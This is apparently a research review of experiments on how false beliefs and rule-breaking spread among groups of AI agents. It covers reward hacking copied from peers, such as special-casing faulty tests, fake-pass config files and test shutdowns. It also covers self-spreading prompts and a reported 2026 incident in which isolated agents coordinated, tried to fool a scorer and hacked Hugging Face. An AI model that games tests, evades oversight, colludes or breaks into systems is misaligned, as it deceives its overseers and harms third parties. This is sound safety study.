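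In the simulations, the researchers gradually raised the share of stubborn agents from zero to 40% and then lowered it back to zero. Once the whole group had adopted the belief, it kept it even when no stubborn agents were left. The researchers measured this lock-in as the area between the adoption curves for the rising and falling shares, which was 0.067 for a forecast of 22°C, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for 45°C. If a group ignored the stubborn agents until they reached a certain share and then converted all at once, the area would roughly equal that share. On this reading, the implausible 45°C forecast took hold when stubborn agents made up about a quarter of the group, and the plausible 22°C forecast when they made up about 7%.

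Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulation shows that a unanimous group doesn't abandon its belief on its own, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. The formerly stubborn agents stayed in the group as ordinary believers, and an agent whose peers all agree has no reason to answer ABANDON. The simulation doesn't show how much correction the group would resist, because no agent ever argued that the forecast was wrong.

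The evidence also comes from two small models giving one-word answers about tomorrow's weather and traffic. Nobody could have looked up the right answers, so the experiment does not show whether a fact that agents can check would break the consensus.

De Marzo and colleagues came closer to testing removal. In their groups of agents with opposing opinions, they gradually replaced stubborn agents on one side with stubborn agents on the other. A group kept its opinion well after the pressure had changed direction, then switched abruptly at a point that their formula predicted fairly accurately. Two groups with the same members and the same number of stubborn agents could therefore hold opposite opinions, depending on which side had pressed them earlier. The agents had no memory, so the earlier pressure could affect them only through their peers' current opinions.

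Enough opposition can therefore undo a lock-in, and some groups, including the one on renewable energy, recovered without opposition. The retention prompt included the agent's existing belief, which De Marzo and colleagues' prompt did not. This difference may help explain why Banerjee and Moghaddas saw lock-in even for an implausible forecast.

### Invented claims on a searchable web

Yu and colleagues gave agents more information than a count of believers. They wrote 540 false claims about things that don't exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. The claims covered eight subjects, from commerce to mathematics, and ranged from highly plausible to impossible. A simulated web held 1,618 real background pages, none of which mentioned the invented things.

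Each group had one fabricator, with instructions to promote the claim, and five honest agents. The fabricator first posted a message and an article. In each of the ten rounds that followed, every agent did four things:

1. It searched the web for the claim and saw the titles and excerpts of the top three results.
2. It read its neighbours' messages and its own private notes, then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, with a short message to its neighbours.
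3. It rewrote its private notes for the next round.
4. If it had accepted the claim, it published an article supporting it, which others could find from the next round on.

When asked about the claims alone, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After the ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of honest agents accepted the claim, depending on the model and the network's shape. The shape made little difference to the final acceptance rate for most models, probably because every agent could search the same articles regardless of its neighbours.

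The fabricator normally ran the same model as the honest agents. In a further test on 100 of the claims, Qwen3-8B always played the fabricator. The table compares the two arrangements in groups where everyone read everyone:

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fabricator runs the same model | Fabricator runs Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
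| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently more resistant. When the fabricator ran the same model as the agent it was trying to persuade, acceptance rose with size from Qwen3-8B (84.4%) to Qwen3-32B, and Claude Opus 5 accepted more claims than Claude Sonnet 5. But a stronger model may also be a more convincing fabricator. When Qwen3-8B was the fabricator for every model, Opus accepted fewer claims than Sonnet, and the larger Llama accepted fewer than the smaller one, though size still didn't clearly help the Qwen models. A model's rate in the main experiment therefore reflects its skill as a fabricator as well as its tendency to believe one.

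Acceptance also affected what agents recommended. For 260 of the claims, the researchers later asked each honest agent to name three items of the relevant kind, such as three wristbands. The invented item appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of answers, depending on the model and whether the agent searched again.

### Whether accepting such a claim is a mistake

An agent that finds articles about a new wristband, and nothing against them, might reasonably believe that the wristband exists, since people learn about most new products in much the same way. Nobody had warned the agents about a fabricator, and the background pages could not contradict claims about things they never mentioned. Because all 540 claims were false, the experiment also can't distinguish a model that judges sources well from one that is reluctant to accept anything new.

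The claims at the impossible end of the scale may answer this objection only in part. The four Qwen models accepted 82.4% of them on average, compared with 97.8% of the highly plausible ones. One of the impossible claims was that a 2024 paper had identified the largest prime number, although Euclid proved that no such number exists. Because this claim was partly about what the paper said, and a paper can say something impossible, some of the agents that accepted it may have meant only that the paper existed.

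Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a better test in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* because they included true claims. They showed four models news reports about invented people, some true in the invented setting and some false. The models accepted both kinds at nearly the same rate, which is unsurprising since nothing in the reports distinguished the true ones from the false ones. So believing one report about an unknown person is not in itself a sign of poor judgement.

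The models went wrong when the same report appeared several times under different outlets' names. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
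| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A reprint adds no evidence, so three copies with the note should persuade an agent no more than one report does. The note had no effect on the two smaller models. It led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject even the true claims, although the model had accepted most single reports. The effect of copies didn't depend on forcing a yes-or-no answer. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

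One of Yu and colleagues' transcripts shows the same mistake. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 read that Amazon had a secret drone division called Project Bindweed. It sensibly answered "uncertain" because only one source named the division. In the next round, its search returned two articles making the claim, and the agent accepted the claim because "two independent sources" now confirmed it. Both articles originated in the fabricator's invention, and the agent then published a third article repeating it.

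It had no good way to check, because search results showed only titles and excerpts. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method can generally tell repetition from independent confirmation from the reports alone. Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and three reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The claim is 93% likely to be true if the reports are independent, but only 70% likely if two of them copy the third. The texts could be identical in both cases, so an agent that sees only the texts will misjudge the probability in at least one.

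*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models tested gave exact repetitions of a message much less weight than they would have given separate messages. This offers limited protection when each article is worded differently, as in Yu and colleagues' groups.

The objection is strongest for Qwen3-8B, which accepted 88.1% of claims when one fabricated article appeared among ten search results and there was no discussion. Repetition therefore can't explain much of that model's acceptance. The objection is weaker for an agent that asks for independent confirmation and then mistakes a retelling for that confirmation.

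### After the fabricator leaves

To test persistence, Yu and colleagues stopped the fabricator before round 5 and let the honest agents continue to round 10, with their notes intact and the existing articles still on the web. They ran this test only with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For claims at every level of plausibility, acceptance at round 10 was within 0.8 percentage points of its level at round 5. Among Llama agents, for example, acceptance of the implausible claims went from 50.5% to 49.8%. Keeping the fabricator active for those rounds raised acceptance at round 10 by at most 2.6 points.

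This persistence could come from social reinforcement, which Banerjee and Moghaddas studied, or from stored evidence. With social reinforcement, each agent keeps a belief because its peers hold it. Correcting one agent at a time will fail, because that agent still sees a believing majority and adopts the claim again. Restarting all the agents with empty contexts would work, because no agent would be left to endorse the claim. With stored evidence, agents keep a belief because they keep finding the same documents. Restarting them would not work, because they would find the documents again.

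Yu and colleagues measured how much messages, notes and web search each contribute to the initial spread by switching some of them off for Qwen3-8B agents. With all three available, agents accepted 84.4% of claims, compared with 85.0% with web search alone and 27.5% with messages alone. When honest agents published nothing, acceptance was still 83.1%. Most agents therefore seem to have got the belief directly from the fabricator's articles rather than from one another, so the high acceptance rates are weak evidence that false beliefs spread between honest agents.

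These tests don't show which route sustains a belief after the fabricator leaves. Agents with notes but no messages or web search accepted only 6.6% of claims, but they had never seen support for the claims, so they had nothing to remember. Deleting the articles after round 5 would show whether the notes alone are enough to sustain a belief. The answer may depend on the model, as the effect of condensed memories did in Xu and colleagues' tests.

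Yan and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted in a setting with no web. After a false witness testified once and left, 273 of the remaining agents still referred to the testimony in the last round, and 197 of those accepted the location it gave. When the witness stayed, agents mentioned the lie more often, but the groups' final answers were much the same. The testimony stayed in the discussion record, so it acted as a stored document even though nobody had published it.

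A stored document can also keep a claim in circulation without endorsing it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write short news articles over five rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one version, the models' source material included the previous round's articles, and in the other it included outside accounts instead. By the last round, the models had begun to report the false claim as something people say. Reusing the articles had raised the share of articles that contained the full claim by 7.29 percentage points, while the share that endorsed it had fallen by 8.33 points.

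Liu's experiment supports the stored-evidence mechanism only indirectly, because false accounts kept coming in from outside. When Liu removed the false detail from the reused articles, later writers mostly kept reproducing it, presumably from those outside accounts.

### Correction after a claim has spread

Yu and colleagues tested four remedies on groups of Qwen3-8B agents:

| Remedy | Agents accepting the claim | Claims that all five honest agents accepted |
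|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" labels on the background pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One refutation article per claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction broadcast to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The reminder and the labels were in place from the start, while the refutation and the broadcast came after round 5, when the fabricator had left. The labels had little chance of working, because the official pages contained nothing about the invented things. The two later remedies worked better, but they required someone to already know which claim was false.

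Some agents may also never have seen the refutation article. A search returned only three results, and by the end of round 5 the fabricator and five honest agents could have published up to 30 articles supporting the false belief. The broadcast reached every agent, which could explain much of its advantage.

The broadcast announced that a review had found the claim false but gave no evidence. A notice like this might work just as well against a true claim, and Yu and colleagues included no true claims to test this. An attacker could also imitate such a notice. Xie and colleagues' agents spread false claims far more readily when the wording cited an administrator or company policy.

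Corrections from peers may be less effective than an official notice. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small models answered questions and then read the answers of six scripted peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were divided.

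Misleading produced a much larger increase than correcting, 47.3 points compared with 18.8, but three of the six peers in the divided condition gave the right answer, so that condition already included some correction. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, differ much less. Questions that a model gets wrong are also probably harder for it, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time whether they were right or wrong. In Hu and Qu's experiments, too, repetition corrected wrong answers nearly as often as it overturned right ones.

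Corrections can also remove beliefs that are still justified. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and every model chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority. When another candidate had the highest score, models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score and was therefore still the right choice, they kept B only 46.7% of the time.

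Letting the models write a short explanation before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructing five models to review the remaining evidence added only about nine points on this task. This suggests that when a false sales figure is withdrawn, a procurement agent that has placed several orders may also cancel an order that other records still support.

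## Experiments on the spread of rule-breaking

An agent can copy a peer's behavior without accepting any false claim. A coding agent that sees a teammate cheat on a test may know exactly what the teammate did and what the rules say. If it then cheats too, a factual correction won't help, because the agent doesn't hold a false belief.

Agents have also broken rules together outside experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. But only an experiment can show that one agent's violation caused another's. Most experiments so far concern reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

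### A test that correct code fails

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. At least 80% of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a test file in which one expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed one test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and agents that could not complete the task were supposed to write ABORT and explain. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

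In teams, each agent could also open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so the record listed working cheats as accepted and honest code as rejected.

### What the rise from 7% to 94% includes

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

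These figures exaggerate the teammate's effect. Each team produced its own record, so a problem that tempted agents to cheat would both put more cheats in the record and make the agents reading it more likely to cheat. The team instructions also contained an extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. The sentence was enough to produce cheating without a peer. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

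A later experiment set the number of accepted cheats in the record directly:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example of cheating roughly doubled gpt-5.6-luna's already high cheating rate and accounted for nearly all of gpt-4.1's cheating. In every case, one example caused most of the increase, whereas in earlier experiments majorities usually needed many members to shift agents' opinions. Cheating of this kind therefore looks more like a simple contagion than a complex one.

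Seeing an accepted cheat had the same effect on the other OpenAI models in the study and on two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Labels, an audit and a reviewer

Vaid next kept the cheat the same and changed how the record described it. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time. When the record included one more line about an audit reversing the acceptance and penalising the teammate, they still copied it 68% of the time. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. They could still tell that it worked, because they could run the visible tests themselves and see it pass.

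In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided on the label, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Such a reviewer can keep a cheat out of the finished product, but the cheats stayed in the record where other agents could read them, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one (34%) cheated. It is unclear how much of the 34% the rejected cheats caused, because agents in the other experiments with no cheat in view broke the rule between 0% and 44% of the time, depending largely on whether they had read the acceptance sentence.

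### Permission or method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is permitted, or the record may simply supply a method that works, which agents otherwise lack because every honest solution fails. Some agents received a sign of acceptance without a cheat to copy, and others received a cheat without any sign of acceptance. Putting four groups of gpt-5.6-luna agents from three of the experiments side by side gives:

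| | No cheat in the record | A teammate's cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Sign of acceptance | 44% | 96% |

Acceptance and a cheat each produced a great deal of cheating on their own. Acceptance alone multiplied the odds of cheating by about 13, and a cheat alone by about 29. If the two effects were independent, agents with both should cheat with odds of about 23 to 1, or 96% of the time, which matches the result. The match is weak evidence of independence, since many other ways of combining the effects would also give a rate close to 100%. But the table does rule out either one as the full explanation for this model's cheating.

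The acceptance sentence may also work as an incentive. Agents learn from it what will count as success, which is different from learning that they may break the rule.

Several other results show that a working method isn't enough to make agents copy a cheat. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record attributed the same cheat to the agent's own earlier attempt. Adding a note that the test was known to be faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra, although the method was still there to copy. Copying fell less in gpt-5.6-luna, from 95% to 81%. Neither explanation accounts for why agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that another agent had written but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written.

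Vaid also used a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, to look for a sign of permission inside Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's scale runs from 0, when the model works alone, to 1, when the prompt says that cheating is permitted. A peer's cheat scored 0.49 when labeled as accepted and 0.35 without labels, with confidence intervals that overlap considerably. Most of the signal was thus present without labels. A peer's cheat may imply permission however it is labeled, or the probe may respond to any text about getting past tests.

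Agents often cited past acceptance in their written reasoning, for example "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid gives this evidence less weight than the label experiments because such explanations can be unreliable.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether models' compliance with a regulation depended on news of a peer's punishment, which doesn't show an agent how to break a rule. When the fine was small, Qwen 3.5 Flash complied 84% of the time with no news of a peer, 52% when a peer had escaped punishment and 100% when a peer had been fined. Kimi K2.5's rates were 38%, 28% and 100%, and GPT-OSS-120B's hardly changed. Each rate comes from only about 25 answers, and news of a peer's escape may inform an agent about the risk of a fine rather than about what the group tolerates.

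### Warnings from honest agents

An honest teammate could undo much of the effect by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, the warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat left the number almost unchanged, at 53. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

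The effect of a warning depended on when and where it appeared. Once the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An honest agent's note above its own code in the record made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without it. Vaid recommends warning teams before the system accepts any work, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

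### New problems and larger networks

To test whether cheating becomes a habit, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Both problems were in the same conversation, so the agents could still read the earlier cheat and their response to it. The tendency to cheat lasted mainly while that text was available, since the rates were 39% and 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

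Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and read the unlabelled code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from the honest agents held the final share to 12%.

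The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the 11% that cheated initially had probably not seen a cheat. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the tests, compared with fewer than 1% of those with an empty record. This suggests that seeing honest work fail can start the cheating, which neighbours then copy.

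On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Because each agent worked on only one problem, this was a separate, failed attempt to spread cheating through a network. The evidence of spread through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem. The same experiment found somewhat more cheating in random networks than in clustered ones (34% against 26%), as expected of a simple contagion, but the design had little power to detect such a difference.

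### A different ranking of models

Vaid's agents ran released models with no special training. Muralimohan and colleagues, whose work Vaid cites, first induced one agent to cheat and then tested whether it influenced others. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*.

Hu and colleagues trained small open-weight models on documents about testing software and then rewarded them for passing tests. A Qwen model learned to add a configuration file that makes failing tests appear to pass. A Gemma model learned to shut down the test program before it could record a failure. Other models then solved new problems with up to ten of these submissions as reference material. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check. With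 ten references, the rates included:

| Model | Configuration file, first attempt | Early shutdown, first attempt | Configuration file, after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

On first attempts, a Claude model cheated most and a GPT model least, the reverse of Vaid's ordering. The two studies tested different versions of these models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that honest code always fails in Vaid's task, so every agent is in a situation similar to the one measured in the last column. That column covers only problems on which the model's first attempt failed and it then saw the test results. GPT-5.5 cheated on about a quarter of those. The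 column's rates are noisy because some models rarely failed at first.

The form of the cheat also mattered. Hu and colleagues suggest that models adopted the configuration file more readily than the command to shut down the program because the file looks like ordinary testing equipment, while the command has no obvious connection to the problem. They also note that a low rate can mean that a model couldn't carry out the cheat. That explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments, because the model identified the faulty test every time.

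Cheating could also pass from a planner to a coder. Llama 3.3 70B never adopted the configuration-file cheat from reference code on its first attempt, and did so only about 1% of the time after a failed attempt. But when the Qwen model wrote the plan, Llama cheated on 16.0% of problems in a single attempt and on 40.9% when both models could revise their work. Llama never cheated when the planner was untrained. A plan is an assignment, so a coder may carry it out without treating the cheat as its own choice.

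### Why hard problems help cheating spread

Hu and colleagues also ran chains in which each agent received passing submissions from the one before, and only the first agent had learned to cheat in training. While cheats are still rare among the submissions, their share is multiplied at each step by about

R = kθ/u

where k is the number of submissions an agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes honestly when none of them is. Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

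Suppose an agent reads five submissions and has a 10% chance of copying a lone cheat. If it solves 80% of problems honestly, R is 0.63 and cheating fades. If it solves 30%, R is 1.67 and cheating spreads, although the agent is no more willing to cheat than before. Only passing code moves down the chain, so when agents solve fewer problems honestly, later agents see fewer honest examples. Vaid's task is the extreme case, in which no honest code ever passes.

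Across all problems, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. But on hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the trained agent had left, and in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents the early-shutdown cheat became more common. Comments justifying it also became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

A sign that code has passed a check can mislead reviewers too. Every verifier that Hu and colleagues tested reduced the number of cheats in the delivered code, but most approved more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests. The verifiers that let through almost no cheats also rejected some genuine solutions.

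### Ideas that ask agents to pass them on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that come with a request to spread them, whereas nobody asked the agents in the coding experiments above to spread a cheat. A program repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept the versions that spread best. The researchers gave the resulting prompt to one agent in a team of six, which could only send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

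Benign causes such as whale welfare spread more easily than harmful ones. A call for AI supremacy persuaded agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but none running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted the message sometimes dropped their coding task and wrote scripts to keep the message in place, though the most harmful actions were rare.

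In a second setting, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in files. Some prompts also demanded an action, such as deleting a user's files or running an unknown script. Agents that had saved the message in the file that becomes part of their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never brought the subject up. A message may last much better when an agent reads it as its own instructions than when it finds it in a file, which could help explain why Vaid's carry-over nearly vanished when a new agent had only notes.

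More capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to the demands for action, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them even when they were already in its instructions. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the standing instructions gave almost complete protection. Vaid's warnings worked less well after agents had accepted a cheat, but those warnings came later and from a peer. An instruction to copy a message is also easier to recognise as suspicious than a teammate's working code.

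Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited. When they moved the experiment to a simulated social network, their usual method produced no idea that kept spreading, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and partly because unrelated posts diluted the idea.

Agents can be influenced by text that contains nothing a warning could identify. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent toward a concept using text with no apparent connection to that concept. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents, but it persisted.

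*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents in repeated three-player games drifted toward antisocial behaviour, and that repeating the system prompt often made the drift worse. Because these games reward exploitation, some of the drift may come from agents responding to incentives rather than imitating one another. Good conduct can spread in similar ways. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes agents trained to use discussion to persuade others to cooperate. They could also do this in social dilemmas outside their training.

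## Observed cases outside designed experiments

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking skills. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In this case, beliefs and habits passed between agents that had real tools and days to use them. Nobody had planted a false claim or told any agent to persuade the others, but there was no control group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents wrote and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI,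 they studied the agents’ messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote before acting.

### How the agents found one another

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended.

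OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Of those that took part in the attack, about 95% ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal store of software packages and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents gave themselves names, divided up work and began to call themselves a "collective".

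### A true statement about a different scorer

Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They avoided relying on it because they believed an automated scorer would read each run's transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way.

They had good reasons to believe this. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the agent submits the flag and a second AI agent, the judge, concludes from the full record that it used the intended flaw. In the published benchmark, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes under this rule. The agents' instructions also stated that they would fail if they used any other approach.

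But OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The agents had read the paper correctly but wrongly assumed that OpenAI scored them the same way.

They passed this assumption on to newcomers. One post that OpenAI quotes cited the paper and warned that a flag obtained by the shortcut "MAY FAIL". About ten hours after the board began, the agent that founded it handed its work over to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. In the handover notes, the founder stated an inference as a fact, writing that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it checked how an agent got the flag. OpenAI gives no time for the post with the warning, so the caveat was not necessarily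 dropped between the two. After reading the notes, the new agent reasoned that it did not need to inspect the source code because its predecessor had already inspected some of it. Agents in the pipeline experiments passed on unchecked premises in much the same way.

Their belief about the scorer led agents to assume that it would search each transcript for the first appearance of the flag. They concluded that an agent that had seen its flag too early was "poisoned" and could not pass even if it later solved its task properly. Some agents warned newcomers not to look.

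Wijk and colleagues estimate that most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face went into finding ways to mislead the scorer. The investigators told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents put "nearly all of their effort" into convincing the scorer. The agent that had inherited the founder's notes coordinated much of this work. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The attack grew out of the same effort, as agents hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

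A correct belief about the scorer might not have kept the agents out of other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that, during training in May, could not find a file it needed and used someone else's exposed credential to look for it on Hugging Face. That agent had no reason to worry about this scorer. The false belief explains what the July agents were looking for better than it explains why they were willing to break in.

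### Beliefs that the agents could check

The agents also formed theories about why their containers, the isolated virtual computers they worked in, sometimes reset. They cared because they hoped a reset would give them a fresh copy of the program they had to attack. An early theory was that memory shortages caused the resets. As more containers reset, agents reported resets that happened when little memory was in use, and the theory lost support. One agent announced that resets came at regular intervals, predicted the next one and urged a team to prepare for it. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly said so.

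The coordinating agent hoped instead that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the tasks, and it sent other agents to look for a link. They found none. The coordinating agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

| Belief | Basis | Evidence that could reach the agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
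| A scorer will read the transcripts | Published paper and code, task instructions | No scores came back | Directed work for days |
| Memory shortages cause resets | An early reset | Later resets on other agents' computers | Lost favour after counterexamples |
| Resets follow a schedule | A few resets | The predicted time passed | Other agents rejected the prediction |
| Hugging Face is connected to the tasks | A hope, for reasons unknown | A search of its systems | The coordinator seemed to lose interest |

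The main difference seems to be whether evidence could reach the board. Many agents experienced resets and could describe them to the others. But an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never saw its score. If an agent had submitted the shortcut flag and passed, the others would not have known. Agents tried to learn how scoring worked, but the group did not find out whether an agent had passed from any of the attempts that Wijk and colleagues could follow.

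The belief also discouraged agents, even those who weren't certain of it, from submitting a flag, which was the one test that could have contradicted it. For example, an agent that was 95% sure the scorer would reject its flag would expect a 5% chance of passing if it submitted at once, so it would keep working as long as it thought the group's research offered better odds.

In the cascade models, one modest piece of public evidence can overturn a long run of agreement. Reports from other agents overturned the theories about resets in this way. The agents had no similar evidence about the scorer, and additional believers didn't make that belief more likely to be true, because they all relied on the same paper and similar instructions.

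A weakness of this comparison is that the belief about the scorer came from a published paper, while the theories about resets were agents' guesses from a handful of events. Agents may have given up the guesses more easily because they had less evidence for them, and four beliefs are too few to separate the effect of a good source from the effect of missing feedback. Failed predictions also did not make the agents much more cautious. After two large waves of resets, another agent inferred that they came at regular intervals and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came when it expected one.

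### How participation spread

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the result and posted it on the board. Wijk and colleagues tracked 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%, though some may have taken part only briefly.

An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and labelled their apparent reasons. Most agents had several:

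| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, but if the labels are right, most agents joined because the attack looked useful for something they already wanted, and only a quarter joined because of an assigned role. But nearly all of them wanted information about the scorer, and agents on the board had spent two days treating the scorer as the main obstacle. Other agents may have influenced them mostly through that shared belief.

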